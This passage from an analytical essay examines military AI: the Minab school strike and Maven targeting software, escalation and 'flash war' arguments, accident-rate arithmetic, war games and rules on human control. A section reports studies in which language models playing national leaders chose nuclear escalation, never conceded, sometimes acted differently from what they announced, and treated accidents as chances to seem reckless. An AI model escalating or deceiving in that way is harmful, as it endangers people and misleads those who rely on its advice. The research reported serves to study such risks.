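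NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is puzzling, since a commercial image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Perhaps the officials' images were less clear, or nobody checked them for signs of a school.

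By these accounts, the inquiry blamed people for relying too much on the software and did not find that the software had malfunctioned. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted by Military Times also blamed people, for giving Maven outdated information. Maven did recommend the site as a target for the first day, but the site would have been an obvious recommendation if it had been a Revolutionary Guard naval base, as recorded.

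Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests some of the staff had been relying on a check that Maven did not yet perform, or did not perform well enough.

Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes a UN fact-finding mission's harsher finding that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and the attack reckless. It cited civil society organisations that thought the most likely explanation was failed verification and outdated intelligence. The mission reached a similar finding about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The United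 States denies carrying out that strike, and no public evidence links it to targeting software.

Lack of time was probably only part of the problem at Minab. Anyone who opened a recent image could have seen within minutes that a wall separated the building from the base, and the school had its own website. But checking had to be someone's job, and a deadline makes it easier to skip a check that nobody is assigned to do. The deadline came from the wish to strike before Iran could respond, which is a real advantage of attacking quickly, but it didn't require the school to be among the first 1,000 targets.

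### More checking or more strikes

The strongest argument that software makes targeting more careful is that it takes over dull work that people do badly. A program can compare every record with the latest images and with notes in other systems, such as the one from 2019. Analysts who no longer spend most of their day collecting data could look for signs of civilians instead. Without Maven, a staff under orders to strike 1,000 targets in a day might have checked them even less.

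However, commanders decide how to use the time that software saves. In Iran they struck far more targets, while the Pentagon dismissed most of its specialists in protecting civilians. Maven didn't cause those cuts, but they conflict with Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction that human judgement would become more valuable as machines made prediction easier. The demand for judgement may have risen, as they expected, without the Pentagon supplying more of it.

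Both sides could be right. Suppose that a staff without the software strikes 100 targets a day, 2 per cent of them by mistake, while a staff with it strikes 1,000, 1 per cent of them by mistake. Each strike with the software is half as likely to be a mistake, but the number of mistakes a day rises from two to ten. An advocate of the software could answer that the first staff would eventually strike the same 1,000 targets and make 20 mistakes. That holds if the list of targets is fixed before the war, but not if planners add targets because the software makes them easy to find.

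Armed forces could settle much of this with records they may already have. A system like Maven could log how long each reviewer had a target open, which images they looked at and how old those images were. Armed forces would also have to count the proposed targets that reviewers refused. If the time per target and the share of refusals both fell as the number of targets rose, the software was probably increasing the number of strikes without making reviews more careful. Refusals could also fall because the proposals had improved, so a separate team would need to recheck a random sample. Planners could also test reviewers in exercises by adding a few schools labelled as barracks to the target list.

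To find out whether the mistakes became rarer, investigators would need to compare civilian deaths per 1,000 targets of similar kinds before and after a force adopted the software. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give Congress its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, but that report covers only one strike out of more than 13,000.

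## Arguments about escalation and accidental war

The mistakes in Minab, in Kuwait and over the Red Sea happened in wars that governments had already chosen to fight. Many scholars worry more that fast or numerous autonomous weapons could start a war nobody chose, or turn a small war into a large one. Much of their argument concerns crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first. They rely mostly on deduction because there is very little to observe. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that it is still hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect stability between nuclear powers.

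### The fear of being hit first

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A temptation to shoot first that is too weak to matter by itself can grow as each man takes the other's temptation into account.

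How strong the temptation is depends on what the first blow achieves. If a government strikes first, it suffers the harm of a war it has started. If it waits, it suffers the greater harm of a war its rival has started, but only if the rival really attacks. Striking first therefore does less expected harm when

probability that the rival will attack > harm if we strike first ÷ harm if they strike first

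Suppose the harm is 80 for a country that strikes first and 100 for one that waits and is attacked. The government should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 80 per cent likely. If new weapons make a first strike so effective that the side launching it suffers only 20, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, so each government has more reason to expect an attack simply because it knows the other's threshold has fallen too.

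Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that swarms of autonomous drones would lower the threshold for attack. Swarms could be cheap, and they would be hard to stop because they could attack from many directions at once. They might also target the radars, antennas and command posts on which nuclear forces depend. An attacker might doubt that it could disarm a nuclear power this way, but Altmann and Sauer think the possibility alone would make both sides more nervous.

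Horowitz has worried about this since at least 2019, when he published "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk in which he examined how greater speed and weaker human control could affect deterrence. At an event described in NTI's *Risky Business*, he pointed out that fighting at machine speed can bring a faster defeat as well as a faster victory. A government that fears losing a conventional war very quickly may doubt that it would have time for a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It could respond by planning to launch them on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, or by letting commanders launch them without a further order. Both measures save time by removing chances to discover a false alarm.

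The best objection is that robots can absorb a first strike. If a surprise attack destroys 2,000 of a country's 10,000 scattered drones, nobody has died and 8,000 drones are left. The country loses little by waiting, so it has little reason to attack on suspicion. An aircraft carrier with thousands of people on board is a much more tempting target. But the objection holds only if the drones are scattered and can work without a few vulnerable control centres, so it doesn't apply to a government that fears for its command posts.

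Cheap defences may also remove the advantage of striking first. In Cowden's example of two six-ship fleets, the fleet that strikes first wins because its enemy can stop only 36 of its 48 missiles. If cheap interceptors let each ship stop eight missiles instead of six, the enemy stops all 48 and the first strike achieves nothing. However, the attacker can also buy more missiles and choose where to use them. A country that spreads 1,000 short-range interceptors evenly over ten bases has 100 at each, so an attacker with 200 drones can overwhelm any one base.

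Nuclear forces are harder to destroy by surprise than those who warn about swarms suggest. Horowitz notes that an attacker would have to find every mobile missile launcher, track them all at the same time, pass on their locations and hit them before they moved. Tracking submarines would take a very large number of sensors, better batteries and a way to communicate under water. A cautious attacker would probably not rely on all of this working the first time.

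### From a market crash to a "flash war"

Schelling's householder and burglar are both afraid. A war could also begin without fear on either side, if opposing machines respond to each other in ways their owners didn't foresee. The usual analogy is the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010.

According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, an investment firm used a program that day to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts whose price follows the stock market. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly sold them on, largely to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, and the price fell further. The sale took 20 minutes instead of the usual hours. The Dow Jones index dropped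 by more than 9 per cent, most of it within minutes.

The exchange in Chicago stopped the fall in the futures with a five-second pause, triggered automatically when the next trades threatened to push the price down too far. Buyers came back during the pause, and the price began to recover. The fall was too small to trigger the separate "circuit breakers" that could halt the whole stock market, and regulators introduced breakers for individual stocks only afterwards. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had gone through at absurd prices.

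The causes of the 2010 flash crash are still in dispute. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator held him at least partly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) suggests that several causes probably combined. If the trader did deceive other people's trading programs, the crash is also a warning that enemies could learn how an autonomous weapon responds and exploit it.

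Scharre has called the military equivalent of a stock-market flash crash a "flash war", for example in Foreign Policy (2018). In one possible case, two countries' drones patrol close to each other during a crisis. One drone swerves because of a fault, and the other side's software classifies the move as an attack and fires. The first side's software responds to a real shot by firing at everything nearby. Drones further away receive the alert and join in, all before either headquarters understands what happened. Neither country could have tested for this, because each keeps its software secret from the other.

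Altmann and Sauer add a harmless example from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. The price rose over weeks, and people had time to step in but weren't watching, so slowing machines down isn't enough to prevent such spirals.

War has no equivalent of the Chicago pause. An exchange can stop everyone who trades on it at the same moment, so stopping puts no trader at a disadvantage. A government that halts its own weapons leaves them exposed to an enemy that hasn't halted. Nobody can undo the damage afterwards, as the exchanges did when they cancelled trades.

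The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a military circuit breaker, established by treaty. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, all sides would pause or reduce offensive operations by AI systems, while surveillance continued. The paper acknowledges that this could help an aggressor who could take what he wanted without triggering the pause. Another difficulty is that someone would have to count combatants and fronts during a fight that may last minutes, and both sides would have to believe the count.

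### Holding fire and slow decisions

A government can program its own weapons to wait longer before firing without needing a treaty. Altmann and Sauer report that advocates of autonomous weapons argue that machines could delay returning fire because they have no instinct of self-preservation. The earlier formula weighs the harm from a wrongful shot against the harm from letting a real attack through. In a crisis, a wrongful shot may start a war, while letting an attack through may mean losing one drone. If the first is 1,000 times as bad as the second, the drone should fire only when the probability that the attack is real is at least 99.9 per cent, which in practice means holding fire even if it is shot down.

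This is a strong objection to the idea that autonomous weapons must lead to flash wars, and few human pilots would follow such a rule. But the calculation changes if the drones protect a ship, because letting an attack through would then do much more harm than losing a drone. It also changes once war has begun. Somebody has to switch the weapons from crisis settings to war settings, and a force that expects an attack will want to switch early. Its rival can't see which settings are in use, so the force's patience does little to reassure it.

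Another objection is that a clash between machines isn't yet a war. A one-way drone can attack only once, unlike high-frequency traders, which could pass the same contracts back and forth without end. If each side has 100 one-way drones in the area, they can make at most 200 attacks, and the fight is over within minutes. People have to order more aircraft, ships and troops into action to turn it into a war, which takes hours or days, and governments can use that time to telephone each other. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch.

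Defense One (2015) argues that people should serve as "human circuit breakers", and cites a false alarm from the Cold War. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. Satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

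Leaders responding to a flash war would face a harder problem than Petrov did. If he did nothing, he would soon learn that no missiles had landed. After a clash between swarms, leaders would be faced with real wreckage and have to judge whether the clash was an accident while their advisers warned of a second attack. AI Frontiers therefore lists machine speed among the factors that could make people more likely to choose war. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagine a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China in which neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. Cyberattacks are also exempt from the physical limits of fuel and ammunition. Scharre told the podcast host Rodriguez that he expected the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI to be in cyberattacks.

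A "flash war", one that begins and spreads in seconds, seems unlikely outside cyberspace. It is much easier to imagine an incident that unfolds that quickly and leaves leaders with a real crisis and poor information.

### One mistake in 100,000

Large numbers of armed machines could produce such incidents even if the machines never interact. If each machine has a probability p of a wrongful engagement on any day, and there are N machines, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement that day is

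1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each machine has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of making an accidental attack on any given day. A force with 10,000 machines in use would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such attack in a day and a 95 per cent chance over a month. With 1,000 machines, the chances would be about 1 per cent and 26 per cent.

Even an error rate of 1 in 100,000 per day of use would be hard to prove. To be 95 per cent confident of it, testers would need about 300,000 days of use without a mistake, equivalent to running 10,000 machines for a month. An army that wanted no more than a 5 per cent chance of a mistake per month would need a rate of about 1 in 6 million. Testing for that would take the same 10,000 machines almost five years.

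Few wrongful engagements would start a war. At the original rate there would be about three a month. If one in 1,000 of them led to war, the chance of war from this cause would still be very high, at between 3 and 4 per cent a year. Nobody knows the true proportion, but it must be far lower during a war, when the other side already expects to be shot at, and higher on a tense border.

The formula assumes that machines fail independently, but machines that run the same software don't. If one drone mistakes a type of ambulance for an armoured vehicle, every drone with that software will probably make the same mistake. Scharre contrasts this with people, who differ from one another, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. The table compares the formula with the opposite extreme, in which a single hidden flaw affects all the machines on the same day.

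| 10,000 machines, p = 1 in 100,000 a day | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any wrongful engagement in a day | 9.5% | 0.001% |
| Chance in 30 days | 95% | 0.03% |
| Machines that fail when something goes wrong | Usually 1 | 10,000 |
| Average wrongful engagements in 30 days | 3 | 3 |

Shared software turns frequent small accidents into rare huge ones, while the average number of mistaken attacks stays the same. This probably increases the risk of war, because a government can apologise for one stray shot, but thousands of simultaneous attacks look planned. Enemies will also search for flaws in the shared software. A flaw is most likely to appear when conditions change for every machine at once, as they would on the first day of a war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability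 in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of weapons that use AI.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly answer that the formula applies to soldiers too. If a human crew made a wrongful engagement once in 50,000 days on average, and a machine once in 100,000, replacing each crew with one machine would halve the number of mistakes. But armed forces want the machines partly because they can have more of them. If 10,000 machines replace 2,000 crews, the average rises from 0.04 mistakes a day to 0.1.

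Armed forces can also limit how much harm a failing weapon does before someone stops it. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen, while the Israeli Harpy drone can search a wide area for two and a half hours. If both had the same fault, the Harpy would be much more likely to find a wrong target, although it could hit only one. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out. Short flights, small search areas and few weapons per machine therefore reduce the danger even if the software is no better. Using different software in different units would also reduce it, but each version would need separate testing.

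### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

Leaders may also go to war deliberately because machines make it seem less risky. Altmann and Sauer argue that uncrewed weapons keep soldiers out of danger, which is good in itself but lowers the political risk of using force, especially in democracies. They quote Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, who said that drones "make it easier for States to deploy deadly and targeted force" abroad.

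Remotely piloted drones already have this effect, so it is an argument against armed robots in general. Autonomy would add to it if it let a government send more robots, or send them to places where remote control fails. The effect also depends on the enemy, because a government that sends only machines may still have to fear missile attacks on its cities.

Uncrewed aircraft can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people and was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But Iran may have been more willing to fire because nobody was on board. Uncrewed weapons could therefore lead to more small clashes while making each one less likely to grow, and nobody can tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

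### Why each side might delegate

Governments need a strong reason to delegate decisions to machines if doing so is risky. The most common reason is that a rival might do it first, as Robert Work warned in 2016. Game theorists would describe this as a game in which two players each choose whether to keep human approval or delegate. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one side, and the game is the same for the other.

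| | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **We keep approval** | 3 | 0 |
| **We delegate** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Both sides do better if both keep human approval (a payoff of 3 each) than if both delegate (1 each), because delegating together gives neither an advantage and causes more accidents for both. The outcome depends on how much a side gains by delegating alone.

In a simple model, two rival governments each choose whether to keep human approval for attacks or delegate the decision to machines. Each scores 3 if both keep approval and 1 if both delegate. If only one delegates, the other scores 0. If the side that delegates alone scores 4, delegating is better whatever the rival does, and both end up with 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the risk of accidents outweighs the military advantage, so that delegating alone scores only 2, neither side wants to delegate alone,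 but each may still delegate out of fear that the other will. With these numbers, keeping approval is better only if a government thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Reassurance can solve the problem in this second game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where even a government that fully trusts its rival would rather delegate.

Several things could make the second game more likely than the first. Horowitz points out that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to stay in control of escalation, so both have reasons to avoid unreliable machines. He thinks confidence in a second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, matters most. A country with that confidence loses less if a rival gets faster, so it can wait. He therefore expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted by automation than the United States. He also expects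 the danger to be greatest while a technology is new, because people tend to trust it too much then.

Other pressures favour delegation. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that arms races push governments to take risks that fall partly on their adversaries' citizens. A government that counts only its own losses will therefore find delegation more attractive than it would if it counted everyone's. The paper's example is the American atomic bomb, which physicists tested in 1945 although some had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They had begun work partly for fear of a German bomb but tested theirs two months after Germany surrendered, which suggests that a race can continue after its original reason has gone.

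Even in the prisoner's dilemma, restraint can last if the sides face the same choice repeatedly and can catch each other cheating. Suppose they choose every year, and a side that finds its rival has delegated does the same from then on. A side that cheats gains 1 a year until its rival finds out, and loses 2 a year afterwards. If detection takes one year, restraint holds as long as each government values next year at least a third as much as this one. If detection takes five years, each government must value every year at least 80 per cent as much as the year before, which is hard for leaders who may lose office sooner.

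Autonomy is unusually easy to hide because it may depend only on software. Altmann and Sauer write that a country could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. They suggest recorders that would store a weapon's sensor data and its operators' orders, so that inspectors could later check whether a person had chosen the target. Kritski and Almeida (2026) likewise write in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that one difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI's capabilities are hard to measure.

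Scharre doesn't think there is an AI arms race. In the interview with Rodriguez, he noted that AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget and called the rivalry with China a competition over adoption. But in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he warned that governments that believe in a race may cut their testing short. Beliefs matter in the game too. Each side acts on what it expects of the other, so a mistaken belief that the rival has delegated is enough to make both delegate.

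Governments could correct some of these beliefs by talking to each other. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous weapons, modelled on the one the United States and the Soviet Union reached in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships. It would give officers a regular forum to explain why a drone had behaved strangely. This might help leaders decide, in the hours after a clash, whether the other side meant it, though it wouldn't stop the clash in its first seconds.

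## War games and surveys on robots and escalation

No war is known to have started because two countries' autonomous weapons fired at each other, so researchers have studied how people, and lately language models, respond to invented crises. In a war game, players act as commanders or leaders while observers record their decisions and reasons. A game can show that an outcome is possible and how people might reach it, but not how likely it is, because other players might have decided differently.

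### RAND's blockade

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the game closest to the feared "flash war" and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance it, and all of them have autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, says her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. RAND reported in its summary that the speed of autonomous systems did lead to escalation that nobody intended.

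The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, describes the main moves:

- The United States used a cyberattack to cut off a Chinese aircraft carrier from China's AI decision-support system. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
- The United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched.
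- On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
- China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank a Japanese cargo ship that had nobody on board.
- The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew.
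- China fired missiles at both fleets, causing casualties. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

Speed had no obvious role in this sequence. The American and Japanese players sank the submarine after concluding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, which seems to have been a deliberate choice. The foundation's explanation emphasises that the Americans did not understand the one-ship blockade, and that China may have thought it could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft at little risk. Fast weapons may have affected events within each move, but the sequence is better evidence of confusion about what an opponent's software is doing than of a flash war.

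According to the foundation, RAND explains escalation by who makes the decisions and who is in danger. Escalation is least likely when people decide and mostly machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. In the game, the United States and Japan mainly followed the safer pattern and China the more dangerous one. But the safer pattern put the United States and Japan at a military disadvantage, because they mostly reacted while China chose when to escalate. If that happened in a real crisis, it would strengthen the fear that a country loses out by keeping human approval when its rival does not.

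RAND also reports that players changed their weapons' level of autonomy to signal resolve. A ship whose defences fire automatically will respond to an attack even if its captain would rather wait, so switching to automatic fire can work as a threat. In the one instance RAND describes, China did nothing in response, so it is unclear whether the signal worked. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals of a wish to de-escalate.

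The main weakness is that RAND describes only one game, with no second game in which players faced the same crisis with slower or crewed weapons. Crises also escalate without autonomous systems, and this one might have done so.

CNAS and Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran a later tabletop game about encounters with China involving drones and uncrewed ships. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the expert players favoured new safety rules for American and allied machines even if China rejected or broke them. Their view is reasonable if the rules mainly prevent a country's own accidents, since those do harm whatever the rival does. But it is an opinion, and the game did not measure how many accidents the rules would prevent.

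### Losing a drone or losing a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran games that included a kind of comparison RAND's lacked, although he was not studying speed. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes seven games with 28 people who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same incident, in which a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

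All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that lost a crewed aircraft. This is fairly strong evidence for so few games, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, a higher state of alert or a show of force. Their members joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In the other games, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off," and two of the three teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

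Even so, the teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that failing to respond to the loss of a drone would invite further attacks. One team planned to send fighter jets to escort future drone flights and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. The escorts would bring pilots within reach of the missiles that had just destroyed a drone, so a mild response to the first loss could put people in danger.

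The games cannot separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of the four deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar incident, varying whether the aircraft had a pilot and whether the pilot was dead, captured or rescued. Each officer chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Officers therefore seem to respond to an attack on a person as well as to a death.

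Two real incidents fit this result. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. This comparison is much less controlled than the games, because the incidents may have differed in other ways and Russia had already lost a drone before the second. In 2019, after Iran shot down a US drone, President Trump called off a strike and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead. That drone cost $130 million, which suggests that restraint does not depend on the machine being cheap.

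Lin-Greenberg's games ended after a single response, and nobody played Katunia, so they can show what officers would recommend after the first loss but not whether the crisis would then grow or fade. The players acted as a planning staff, but elected leaders might care more about public anger. The Predator was also remotely piloted, not autonomous. If an autonomous drone had fired first, officers on both sides would have had to work out whether anyone had ordered the attack, a problem players didn't face in any of the seven games.

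### More clashes, milder responses

In *Game of Drones*, an early version of this research, Lin-Greenberg expected drones to make clashes more frequent but less intense. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* describes it as moral hazard that leaders are more willing to use force when they can use drones. Lin-Greenberg also reports that another of his war games showed that the other side may similarly shoot down more drones if it expects little retaliation.

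Whether drones make a wider war more or less likely therefore depends on two numbers:

expected wider conflicts = number of clashes × chance that each clash grows

Suppose two rivals with crewed aircraft have 10 shootdowns in a decade, each with a 10 per cent chance of leading to a wider conflict. The expected number of wider conflicts is 1. If drones raise the number of shootdowns to 50 but reduce the chance per shootdown to 1 per cent, the expected number falls to 0.5. If the chance falls only to 5 per cent, it rises to 2.5. Lin-Greenberg's games give good reason to think that the chance per shootdown falls, but they can't show by how much, and they don't measure how many more shootdowns there would be.

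This also explains how Lin-Greenberg's results can be consistent with RAND's. He studied responses to one isolated loss, while RAND's players went through a series of them. In RAND's game, China sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft, and the United States and Japan then sank a crewed submarine. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken as losses mount, particularly in countries with few drones.

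Wong says her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. In the game, the first human deaths changed the players' attitude. "It was a different game after that," she recalls. The dangerous moment may therefore come when a contest between machines first kills someone. This is more likely while crewed ships, submarines and aircraft operate among the robots, as they will for many years.

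The same restraint could weaken deterrence. RAND found that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. An enemy that expects a mild response has less to fear from attacking, so a crew can protect a ship partly because killing the crew would be provocative. A government that replaces crews with drones might make each clash less dangerous but give its rival more reason to start one. But RAND also found that allies may not see replacing crews with drones as a weaker commitment to defend them.

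Games with larger numbers of robots have mostly tested how well the robots fight. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a game about long-range underwater drones in a conflict over Taiwan. The drones looked useful for surveillance, clearing mines and swarming attacks in narrow waters, but they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait, and even large numbers would not be decisive. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a commercial tabletop game adapted to explore how remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles would perform in small battles. Neither game tests the argument that thousands of armed machines would cause enough accidents to start a war.

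### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also had language models, the software behind chatbots, play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

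In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in one of six open-ended games (17 per cent) and in all eight games with a deadline. The samples are small, but the difference is striking.

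This doesn't necessarily show that time pressure makes AI dangerous, because the deadline was the turn on which the game ended, not a limit on how long the model could think. Since no turn followed, a losing model had one last chance to win and, unlike a real leader, would not have to live with the results of a nuclear strike. Payne also acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he can't fully separate its effect from the rest of the story.

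The simulated accidents are more relevant to faulty weapons. The program had a small chance of replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. Both all-out nuclear wars in which GPT-5.2 attacked began with such an accident, although it had already chosen extreme actions. In their written reasoning, models sometimes treated an accident as an opportunity, because the opponent might now believe they were reckless. About 86 per cent of the games had at least one accident, and the three without any are too few to show how much accidents contributed to escalation.

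Payne's instructions may also have encouraged aggression. He gave the models fictional countries and leaders to play, and described one leader as tolerant of risk. A model that behaves recklessly in that role may be following its instructions, and it might give quite different advice to a real official. No people played the same crises, so it isn't clear whether they would have been more careful.

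*Human vs. Machine* (2024), an earlier study, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was presented. He also cites a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who found that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. Both studies tested older models, but the sensitivity to presentation is still a reason for caution. If a change in wording can change a model's choice, the results of one set of games may not hold in another.

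*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract games of this kind offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. It favours giving a model military doctrine, historical cases and the results of human games, then exploring specific scenarios such as a conflict over Taiwan in 2030. That could make the model's reasoning more realistic, but it would not show that the model predicts what governments will do. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players, and conclude in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows where it comes from.

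All these simulations test language models as decision-makers, and none tests fast weapons. Payne's models produced about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or nearly 1,200 words for each decision. A ship's automatic gun does no such reasoning. The simulations are relevant to governments that might ask a language model for advice in a crisis, but they provide almost no evidence about whether automatic defences or swarms would start a crisis.

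### What officers and the public say

Surveys can include many more people than games, but they usually record an attitude or a single choice. In experiments published in 2016, Horowitz found that Americans were more likely to support developing autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also more willing to use the weapons to protect American troops. Both conditions are common in a war, so public opposition may be weakest when leaders are most tempted to use autonomous weapons. However, few respondents had seen the technology in use, and people who support a weapon may not support starting a war with it.

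Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, has surveyed American officers about weapons that use AI and found that they are more willing to trust these weapons when humans oversee them. This suggests that removing people from the decision to fire could make some units reluctant to use weapons their army has bought. But officers' survey answers are weak evidence of what they would do in a crisis, when they might switch a weapon they distrust to automatic because the alternative looked worse.

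A more recent survey, by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), included British members of parliament and the British public. Payne cites it as finding that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. RAND's players seem to have had the same idea when they set their missile defences to automatic. This gives leaders a reason to delegate that does not depend on speed or numbers, but it is dangerous because the threat gains credibility from the risk that nobody will be able to stop the attack. A respondent who finds such a threat credible in a survey might react to it in a real crisis by preparing to strike first.

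The clearest common finding is that people value human life. Lin-Greenberg's players and the officers he surveyed retaliated less for a lost machine than for an attack on a crew, and the mood of RAND's game changed when people died. Horowitz's respondents also cared about protecting troops, but this made them more willing to use autonomous weapons. None of the studies changed only how fast the weapons acted, so they can't show whether speed makes war more likely.

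In a direct test, every team would face the same crisis, but half the teams would have weapons that returned fire before the players could intervene. If 60 per cent of those teams escalated and only 30 per cent of the others did, researchers would need about 42 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With four people per team, that is about 340 players, 12 times as many as Lin-Greenberg had. He notes that national security professionals are hard to recruit because their schedules are demanding. Armed forces already run war games for their own staffs and could recruit that many players much more easily than a university could.

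## Rules on human control in Washington and Geneva

War games and surveys show what people might do in invented situations, but governments have also written rules on how much control people must keep over weapons. These rules are evidence of what governments will give up for that control. Requiring human approval is a small sacrifice when there is plenty of time to give it. The exemptions in the rules are therefore often more informative than the principles, because officials write them where they think the sacrifice would be too great.

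### Directive 3000.09

The central requirement of the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, Horowitz told reporters at the time, according to Breaking Defense.

The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of war and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment also doesn't require manual control. A commander who decides how, when, where and why to use a weapon may have exercised enough judgment.

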